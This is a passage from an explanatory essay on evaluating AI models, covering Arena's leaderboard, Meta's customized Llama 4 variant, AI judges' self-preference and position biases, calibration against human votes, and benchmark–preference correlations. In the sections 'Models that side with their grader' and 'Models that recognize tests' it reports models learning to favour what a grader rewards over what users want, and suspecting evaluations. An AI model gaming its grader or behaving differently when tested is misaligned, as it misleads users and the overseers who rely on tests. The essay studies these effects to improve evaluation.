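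LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that the company should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. That version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

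A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that it had trained on benchmark questions, and blamed uneven quality on technical problems Meta was still fixing. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick a different version for each test without training any of them on the questions.

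The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. The rating may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but it was useless to anyone choosing a model because they could not use the version that had received it. The drop in rank suggests that tuning a model for conversation can greatly raise its rank on a preference leaderboard, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

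Arena now requires a developer who wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to exploit a grader without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader rewarded.

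This is good evidence that such training can teach a model to please its grader, since the versions differed mainly in how much of that training they had received. But it comes from one run of a 2025 model, and safety training might have weakened the effect, so the study doesn't show how often the models people use today behave this way. Evaluators should worry most when the test resembles the training, because a model that has learned what graders reward will then do better on the test than in ordinary work.

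### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. An AI model could do something similar without anyone programming it to, if it can tell a test from ordinary use.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model might behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, but the suspicion makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

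Arena uses this problem to argue for its own approach. In its October 2026 funding announcement, it wrote that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Requests from real users are probably harder for a model to recognize than a standard test, but Arena's prompts are still an unusual mix. Singh and colleagues mention a released sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that refer to Chaucer. A model trained on enough Arena data might learn to recognize that mix.

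### Arena's customers

Arena's neutrality matters more now that it sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's users. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

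The obvious concern is that Arena might favour its customers. People have long had the same worry about credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the borrowers they rate. When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and to rate all publicly released models regardless of commercial interest. It had already argued when it announced the company that staying neutral would be essential to its commercial success.

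That argument is somewhat persuasive, since developers would pay little for evaluations from a site nobody trusted. However, outsiders can check only part of it. They can inspect the published ranking code, but they can't reproduce the ratings without the votes or see who benefits from private versions without knowing about them.

Even if the ranking were perfectly neutral, developers could use the service to learn what Arena's voters like and dislike, and tune their models to those tastes. Arena's operators consider this a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". They are right when people prefer answers that are good for them, but when people don't, tuning a model to their preferences can make it sycophantic, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

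### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection against lucky scores is to choose a version with one set of votes and measure it with another. Suppose Model B's developer offers the publisher five equally good versions, and editors compare each of them with Model A in 300 votes. The best scorer of the five will appear to win about 3 percentage points more often than it really does. The publisher can pick that version and then estimate its win rate from 300 new votes alone. Those votes add a fifth to the 1,500 collected before, which means a lot of extra reading for the editors.

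Publishing every private score would show readers how many versions a developer had tried, but it would also reveal unreleased products. Some developers might then stop testing on a public site, and its users would lose their early look at new models. A limit of three versions is easier to accept. In the earlier example, it would cut the average excess from 20 points with 27 versions to about 8.

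Keeping test items secret makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a developer whose model runs on its own servers can see each question as soon as an evaluator asks it. Writing new items for every round avoids this problem, but it takes experts' time, and the evaluator can't be sure whether a higher score reflects a better model or easier questions. Reusing a few secret items in each round would help tell the two apart, at the risk of leaking those items.

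The publisher is in a better position than a public leaderboard, since no developer is likely to train a model for its trial alone. It could stay in that position by withholding its drafts and editors' votes, but then a developer couldn't fix the weaknesses the editors found. A reasonable compromise would be to share the results for a third of the drafts and keep the rest private for the next comparison.

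## Using AI models as judges in place of people

People's judgments are slow and expensive to collect. GDPval's experts spend about 2,000 hours on each model, and Arena takes days to collect enough votes on a new one. An AI judge, a model that marks or compares answers in place of a person, can make the same number of comparisons in minutes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that cost about $0.001 per comparison. At that price, matching the number of comparisons GDPval's experts make for one model would cost about $2.

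AI judges come in two main forms. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives a question, one or two answers, and instructions for judging them. MT-Bench and HealthBench both use one. Developers train the other form, a reward model, on past votes to score the answers people chose higher than the ones they rejected.

An evaluator can tell a prompted judge to ignore length or explain its verdict. A reward model doesn't take such instructions, but it can learn preferences that voters never put into words. Arena says its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5, but training it required millions of votes. The publisher has 700, so it would have to use a prompted judge.

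### Arena's AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which rates a new model before people have cast enough votes on it. It has four steps.

1. Arena samples real prompts from live battles, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model gives each answer a number, and a formula turns the difference into a probability. If the new model's answer gets 2.0 and its rival's gets 1.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62%, so the new model receives 0.62 of a win.
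4. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and fits the ratings as usual.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released after that. The rank correlation between its ratings and the later live ratings was above 0.98, and most of its scores fell well within the live confidence intervals. This is strong evidence that AutoEval can predict roughly where a new model will rank, because the reward model's training data included no votes on those models.

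### Errors between close rivals

A correlation this high is compatible with many mistakes about which of two similar models is better. The usual formula for rank correlation, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose AutoEval ranks 40 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every *d* is 1, so the correlation is 1 − 240/63,960 = 0.996. AutoEval would have put all 20 of those pairs in the wrong order and still beaten 0.98, because it kept the strong models well above the weak ones.

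Arena also checked head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. When models were within 5 points of each other, neither AutoEval nor the live votes could establish which was better. AutoEval would therefore be a poor way to choose between Arena's top two text models, which are seven points apart.

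### Biases learned from voters

AutoEval's test measures how well AutoEval predicts votes, so the test can't reveal a bias that the reward model shares with voters. If voters favor bold text or flattery, a reward model that gives them higher scores will predict votes better. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to score well with a predictor of Arena votes can also make its wrong answers more convincing.

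A prompted judge can have a stronger bias than people. When Soumik compared formatted answers with plain ones, people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges differed more on length. Three favoured longer answers, one was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, so an evaluator can't assume that one correction will suit every judge.

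Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the best models from a large pool before a live evaluation. The shortlist will favour models that the reward model overrates. People's votes in the live evaluation will correct this, except where the voters share the reward model's bias.

### Self-preference

A model may also favour its own answers when it judges them. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, that model would choose them in 68%. The quality of the answers alone can't explain this difference unless the model detects strengths that people miss.

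Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen model was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own.

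When the same model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers, but an evaluator most needs the judge to be accurate in these cases.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for why a judge might choose its own wrong answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer as often as its own, it wasn't favouring itself.

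They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had given its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For the largest Qwen model, the difference was still 19 points.

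The control convincingly shows that much of what researchers called self-preference was poor judgment. But most of the judges were small or old models, and the bias tended to persist in the larger ones. The reanalysis also doesn't cover Arena's newer finding, which uses people's choices as the comparison. The cause matters to evaluators because the remedies differ. Self-preference is a reason not to let a model judge its own answers, but a judge that can't recognize the right answer will also misjudge other models' answers.

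A more capable judge may still favor its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other AI models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. More capable models did not reliably show less self-preference. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Because AI models decided which answers were equally good, some of the measured bias could reflect differences in quality that those models missed.

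Excluding the judge's own answers may not be enough either. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour related "student" models, such as those trained on the judge's output, and that this bias is harder to detect than others. The choice of judge can also change a ranking substantially. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that with a different judge, Gemini 2.5's win rate on ArenaHard fell from 79% to 49% and its rank from second to eighth, although the reported margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 points. An evaluator should therefore use judges from at least two developers, preferably ones with no model in the comparison.

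### Position bias

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Evaluators measure this by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with 1,200 pairs and four judges that had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge, reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. For long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found a rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset.

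The direction and size of position bias depend on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no overall preference for either position in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a substantial one in the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Suppose the publisher's AI judge compares Model A's and Model B's comments on 300 passages, seeing each pair in both orders. It chooses A both times for 120 passages, B both times for 90, and whichever comment comes first for the other 90. If the publisher had always shown A first, A would have won 70% of the comparisons. If it had always shown A second, A would have won 40%. Counting the 90 contradictory verdicts as ties, each worth half a win, gives A 55%.

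Calling a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes after the answers are swapped removes the advantage of position, but it can also discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, Soumik found that this method lowered judges' accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points. *Tampered ML* (2026) suggests why. Its judges chose between a sound research design and a version with a planted flaw, and often picked the sound one in only one order. In those cases, the more capable judges' explanations identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, according to another AI model that checked them. If the publisher can afford to, it should send pairs with contradictory verdicts to an editor instead of calling them ties.

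### Judges that are consistent but wrong

Repeating a question in exactly the same form is a much weaker check. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models each score 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other for 92%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. The models were also too generous, by 23 and 10 points out of 100.

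The judges were far weaker than the best current models, so these correlations are a poor guide to how well today's judges would perform. The study still shows that averaging a judge's repeated verdicts may not help, because averaging can't remove an error the judge makes every time.

### Calibrating a judge against people

An evaluator can correct some of an AI judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with people's. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges each assess about 25,000 Arena battles between 55 models. The judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by 46 points on average. The judges rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

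The main problem was that narrow wins counted as much as clear ones. The judges marked each answer out of 10 on six criteria, and the answer with the higher average won. People agreed with the judge's choice only 53% of the time, excluding ties, when the difference in marks was small, compared with 85% when it was more than 4 points.

Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win with a probability:

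P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βs*)),

where *s* is A's lead in marks and *β* is a number fitted to people's votes on other models. For one judge, *β* was 0.5, so a lead of 0.5 counted as 56% of a win and a lead of 2 counted as 73%. This cut the average error from 46 rating points to 18 while barely changing the order of the models.

They then used conformal prediction to calculate how far off a new model's rating might be. For 27 models with both human and AI ratings, they divided each model's error by the standard error of its AI rating. For a 90% interval, they took the 26th smallest of these 27 results and multiplied it by the new model's standard error to get the margin on either side of its rating.

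In a test on the other 28 models, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, too wide to separate models with similar ratings. The method also assumes that new models resemble the old ones. If a developer tuned a model to score well with the judge, the real error could be much larger than the interval. The intervals also cover only the difference from people's votes, not biases in the votes themselves.

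### Deciding whether a judge may replace people

The publisher first has to decide whose judgment the AI judge would replace. Its writers preferred Model B and its editors preferred Model A, so no judge can match both. If it chooses the editors, it should still test the judge against an answer key, rather than the editors' preferences, wherever a key exists, as with planted faults.

The editors' agreement with one another limits how often any judge can agree with them. If three editors judge the same pairs and any two agree 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice could agree with an individual editor at most about 82% of the time, so expecting 95% would be unreasonable.

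*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical rule for comparing a model with human annotators. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person did, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it does so for at least half the people.

A judge could pass this test and still favour one of the two models, so the publisher should also check which model its mistakes favour. The editors chose A in 180 of their 300 votes. Suppose the judge chooses A in 204 of the same pairs and agrees with the editors on 224. It has overstated A's share by 8 percentage points. If it then chooses A in 66% of 3,000 new pairs drawn from the same kinds of draft, subtracting those 8 points gives a corrected share of 58%.

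The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 300 pairs. If we treat the votes as independent, the corrected share has a 95% margin of error of 5.9 points. The editors' votes alone had a margin of 5.5 points, so with this simple correction the 3,000 AI verdicts haven't made the estimate more precise. If the judge had agreed with the editors on 90% of pairs, the margin would have been 3.9 points, about the same as doubling the number of editors' votes. But a judge can't reach 90% agreement when the editors agree with one another only 70% of the time.

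In this case, the judge shouldn't replace the editors in choosing between A and B. It could still rule out a much weaker Model C, because an error of a few points wouldn't change that result. On a more clear-cut task, such as deciding whether a comment points to a specific passage, editors would probably agree more often, and the judge might be able to check most of the comments.

The publisher should test the judge separately for each task. *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, and 11 moved four or more places from one benchmark to another. The publisher also needs to repeat the test when the judge changes, which can happen without notice if a developer updates the model. Having editors check a random tenth of the judge's verdicts each month would help catch unannounced changes.

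## How closely preference ratings and benchmark scores agree

Arena tested AutoEval against votes, but its reward model was also trained on votes. Most benchmark scores don't depend on votes, so an evaluator can learn more about both benchmarks and preference ratings by comparing them. If the two methods rank models in the same order, the evaluator can use the cheaper one, but otherwise the evaluator needs to know why they differ before relying on either.

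Researchers usually measure how closely preference ratings and benchmark scores agree with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. A correlation is easy to misread because it also depends on how reliable the two measures are and which models the researchers included.

### Unreliable measures lower the correlation

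Random errors in either measure hide part of the relationship between them. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, a set of preference ratings has a reliability of 0.6, and the true correlation between them is 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.62. The benchmark and the ratings measure nearly the same thing, but noise lowers the observed correlation enough that they could appear to measure rather different things.

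An evaluator who knows both reliabilities can reverse the calculation and recover the 0.9. This works only if the errors are random and unrelated. If both the voters and the AI judge that marks the benchmark favour long answers, their shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction would exaggerate it further.

### A wide range of models raises it

Two measures of AI ability can correlate because newer models tend to do better on both. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better, but the correlation mostly disappears among ten-year-olds. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI points out that models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

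A correlation of 0.9 means that the benchmark accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in ratings, and other factors account for 19%. Suppose an evaluator keeps only models of similar quality, whose benchmark scores have a quarter of the original standard deviation. If the original variance is 100 units, the benchmark's share shrinks from 81 units to 81/16, or about 5, while the other 19 stay the same. The benchmark now accounts for 5 units out of 24, or 21%, and the correlation falls to √0.21 = 0.46, although the benchmark and the voters are the same as before.

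Ratings are also less reliable among models with similar ratings. If random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and true ratings have a standard deviation of 50, the reliability is 2,500/2,525 = 0.99. If true ratings have a standard deviation of only 10, the reliability falls to 100/125 = 0.8. Votes and benchmarks are therefore likely to agree much less among the best few models than a published correlation suggests.

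### Campbell and Fiske's test

Even a high correlation doesn't show that two methods measure the ability they are meant to measure, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). A researcher measures at least two abilities with at least two methods. Scores for the same ability from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different abilities.

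The publisher could try this on two parts of an editing adviser's job, finding errors and advising on structure. Suppose it has a benchmark for each, its editors vote on each separately, and 20 models produce these invented correlations:

| | Votes on finding errors | Votes on structure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for finding errors | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Benchmark for structure | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The measures pass this part of the test because 0.65 and 0.60 are higher than the other two figures. Campbell and Fiske also wanted measurements of one ability by two methods to correlate more strongly than measurements of two abilities by one method. If the editors' two sets of votes have a correlation of 0.90, the measures fail this second part, because 0.65 is well below 0.90. The editors would then probably be voting on a general impression both times, so the publisher shouldn't treat their votes as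 two separate judgments.

### Predicting votes from benchmarks

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, compared benchmark scores with human preference ratings for four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, and paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a seven-point scale.

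Most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. Some of the best predictors had little obvious connection with chat, such as MMLU's questions on nutrition and a test of sorting words. But the benchmarks failed to track preferences in two areas:

- On safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse with the raters. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke, or that safety benchmarks may be poor.
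- On language assistance and open question answering, most benchmarks had no correlation with preferences. Language assistance includes requests such as making a note about a parking space friendlier, which is close to the tact that the publisher wants from an adviser.

The result for question answering is also a failure of Campbell and Fiske's test, since some of the benchmarks consisted of open questions.

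The researchers then fitted an equation to three of the models, used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

All these results depend on only four models. With four models, two unrelated sets of scores will have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about one time in ten. The models also came from one family and differed mainly in size, so anything that improves with size will correlate with anything else that does. A prediction based on size alone might have been just as accurate. Schaeffer and colleagues also found three underlying patterns in the correlations, but four models can't produce more than three, however many abilities there are.

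The study is therefore good evidence that larger versions of Llama 2 did better on most benchmarks and with most raters, but weak evidence that benchmarks could predict which of two similar models from different companies people would prefer. The cases where benchmarks and ratings disagreed are equally uncertain, because reordering a few models could turn a positive correlation negative.

### One dominant factor across benchmarks

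Benchmarks agree with one another quite well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for those in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Epoch AI's description of its method gives these two figures the other way round.) A coding benchmark therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as on another coding benchmark.

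*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one score by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about halfway between the lowest and highest possible results. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks as the opponents, and the paper compares it to rating chess puzzles.

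Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what a single score leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The first such sum accounted for about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, coding and mathematics. The second gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second sum were all versions of Claude, which is why the title includes "Claudiness".

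The second pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike. Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found one factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

A dominant factor may reflect a single underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

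Which explanation is right matters to the publisher. If there is one underlying ability, a model that does well on science and coding will probably also give good advice on a novel. If the abilities are separate, the model will give good advice only if its developer worked on that too, and the benchmark average could be a poor guide.

Preference ratings may also capture something that the dominant factor doesn't. On the French site Compar:IA, ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's index, so the index accounted for about 52% of the variation in ratings. If both measures had a reliability of 0.95, correcting for noise would raise that share to only 57%. The remaining 43% could come from abilities that the benchmarks don't test, or from voters' liking for a certain style.

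### Arena's ratings in autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with 1,507 points. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, and the twelfth-ranked model had 1,489. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that Fable 5 would win 50.3% of decisive votes against Opus 4.6 and 52.6% against the twelfth-ranked model. The gap between the two Claude models was one point by 20 September and remained so on 22 November.

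Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are hard to compare on benchmarks because the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Opus 4.6 led the index when the model came out, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but the leaderboard no longer included it by late October. Fable 5 scored about 65 on 9 June, 60 a week later on a revised index, and 50 on version 4.3. Its scores fell because the tests became harder, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

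A model's score also depends on its settings. In Artificial Analysis's *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored from 35 to 58 depending on its effort setting. The table below therefore compares newer models at matching settings where the sites list them. It uses Arena's ratings from 22 November and Artificial Analysis's scores from late October.

| Model | Arena text rating | Intelligence Index |
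|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,527 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1,520 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 1,512 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,507 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,502 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1,498 | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,476 | 28 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 1,448 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1,493 or less | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 1,493 or less | 55 |

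For the nine models with exact ratings, the rank correlation is 0.92. For the top five alone it is 0.50, because the range is narrower. The choice of these nine also makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because they are all either near the top of Arena's ranking or among its best models for their price. The two OpenAI models scored almost as high as Gemini 4 Carbon on the index but were outside Arena's top 15. Adding them lowers the correlation for all eleven models to at most 0.64.

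Arena and the index differ most in how they compare Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5.1 led by four points on Arena, which means voters would choose it over Gemini 3.8 Flash about 50.6% of the time, but it scored 49 on the index and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* then ranked Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, first on the index. On Arena it was eighth, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

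The index also has weaknesses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, safety filters sent about 8% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so the score partly reflected Opus 4.8's work. The index also doesn't try to measure everyday chat. Version 4.3 gave 30% of the weight to long tasks that a model completes with software tools, 20% to coding, 20% to scientific reasoning and 30% to general tests such as factual recall and reading professional documents.

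### Three explanations for the gap

**Votes may reflect something the benchmarks miss.** Fable 5.2 ranked first for creative writing on Arena but eighth overall, so voters do distinguish between kinds of work. None of the index's main tests includes writing a story or a tactful email, so a model could excel at both without raising its index score. But that omission doesn't show that voters judge writing well, and in experiments, general readers and trained writers have preferred different work.

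**Voters may be unable to see differences on easy prompts.** Suppose two models answer 90% of prompts equally well and split the votes on those prompts evenly, while the better model wins 80% of votes on the remaining 10%, which are harder. The better model would win 53% of all votes, a lead of only 21 rating points. Even if it won every vote on the hard prompts, it would lead by 35 points, about the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November.

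LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) separated out prompts that required things like specialist knowledge or problem-solving. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, was about level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts in general but well behind it on the hard ones.

Recent evidence is more mixed. On prompts about software and IT, the top 15 models on Arena were 22 points apart in November, compared with 34 on all prompts. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were still one point apart. Limiting prompts to a professional subject evidently doesn't by itself make differences between models easier to see, although many software questions are simple and voters may not run the code.

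Easy prompts can shrink a lead to almost nothing, which may be why Fable 5.1 was barely ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Something else must explain why the leader of the index was 25 points behind another model, because easy prompts can't reverse a lead.

**Voters may reward something other than the ability.** Length, formatting and agreeable answers all affect votes, and factuality correlates only weakly with preference ratings. These influences might explain the OpenAI models' low ranks, since adjusting for style greatly raised one of OpenAI's earlier models on Compar:IA. But adjusting for style didn't bring Compar:IA's ratings closer to Epoch AI's index, as it should have if style were the main reason for the disagreement.

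My reading of the autumn figures would be too confident if it picked one cause for every model.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

An evaluator can separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time, because they predict different results.

| Test | Votes reflect something extra | Easy prompts hide differences | Voters reward something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate hard prompts separately | The disagreement remains | Gaps widen and the order moves towards the benchmarks | The disagreement remains |
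| Give both answers the same length, format and tone | The disagreement mostly remains | Little changes | The order moves towards the benchmarks |
| Compare users' results with two models that have equal benchmark scores | The model with more votes helps users more | No clear difference | No clear difference, or the model with more votes helps less |

The evaluator has to label prompts as hard before seeing the votes. Otherwise, they could easily call a prompt hard because the expected model won. The second test also needs care, because tone is part of the ability when the task is to write a tactful email.

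Showing voters a list of confirmed errors would also help. Voters who then change their votes had missed the errors. Those who don't either care more about other qualities or think the errors are minor, and the evaluator can ask them which.

An evaluator could run an easier first check with data that Artificial Analysis already publishes. Its personality benchmark, which is separate from the Intelligence Index, covers qualities such as well-crafted language, easily scanned structure and avoiding sycophancy. The evaluator could find the models that do better on Arena than expected from their index scores, then see which of these qualities they share. Sharing well-crafted language would suggest that voters notice something valuable, while sharing only easily scanned structure would suggest that they like the format. The result would be only a correlation, and it would mislead if the personality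 scores came from judges with the same tastes as the voters.

The publisher can run the first test on votes it already has, as long as someone who hasn't seen the votes labels each passage as difficult or routine. Its editors chose Model A in 180 of 300 comparisons (60%). Suppose A won 75 of the 100 comparisons on difficult passages (75%) and 105 of the 200 on routine ones (52.5%). That difference would be too large to put down to chance if the votes are independent. The overall 60% would then understate A's advantage for a publisher whose drafts mostly have difficult problems, and overstate it for one that mainly needs routine work, such as finding missing verbs.

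## Checking against consistency, use and real outcomes

However the publisher splits up the votes, it still doesn't know whether Model A or Model B helps its writers produce better drafts. Without an answer key or trustworthy votes, an evaluator can test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, observe what people do with its work, or measure outcomes for the people who rely on it. Measuring outcomes is the slowest and most expensive of these, but it comes closest to answering the publisher's question.

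### Consistency: a survey about clean water

Economists often have to judge answers to questions whose correct answer is unknown. For example, clean rivers have no market price, so to find out what they are worth to people, economists describe a policy, name a tax that would pay for it and ask people how they would vote. Economists can still check whether the answers are consistent, because the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.

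Alexander and Kling gave a published survey of this kind to three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They told each model that it was advising a family of four on how to vote. This makes the test stricter, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a bigger improvement has made a mistake, while a survey respondent who offers less might just be tired.

The survey grades water from Level 1, a natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. Alexander and Kling combined three improvements with three areas, priced each combination at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and repeated everything for household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They asked each question ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes, and checked whether the answers responded to three things:

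- **Price.** The share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.
- **Scope.** Bringing all water up to at least Level 2 achieves everything that a Level 3 minimum does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. A whole region that includes the family's own watershed should be worth at least as much as that watershed alone, and a distant watershed should be worth less.
- **Income.** A richer family should be willing to pay more.

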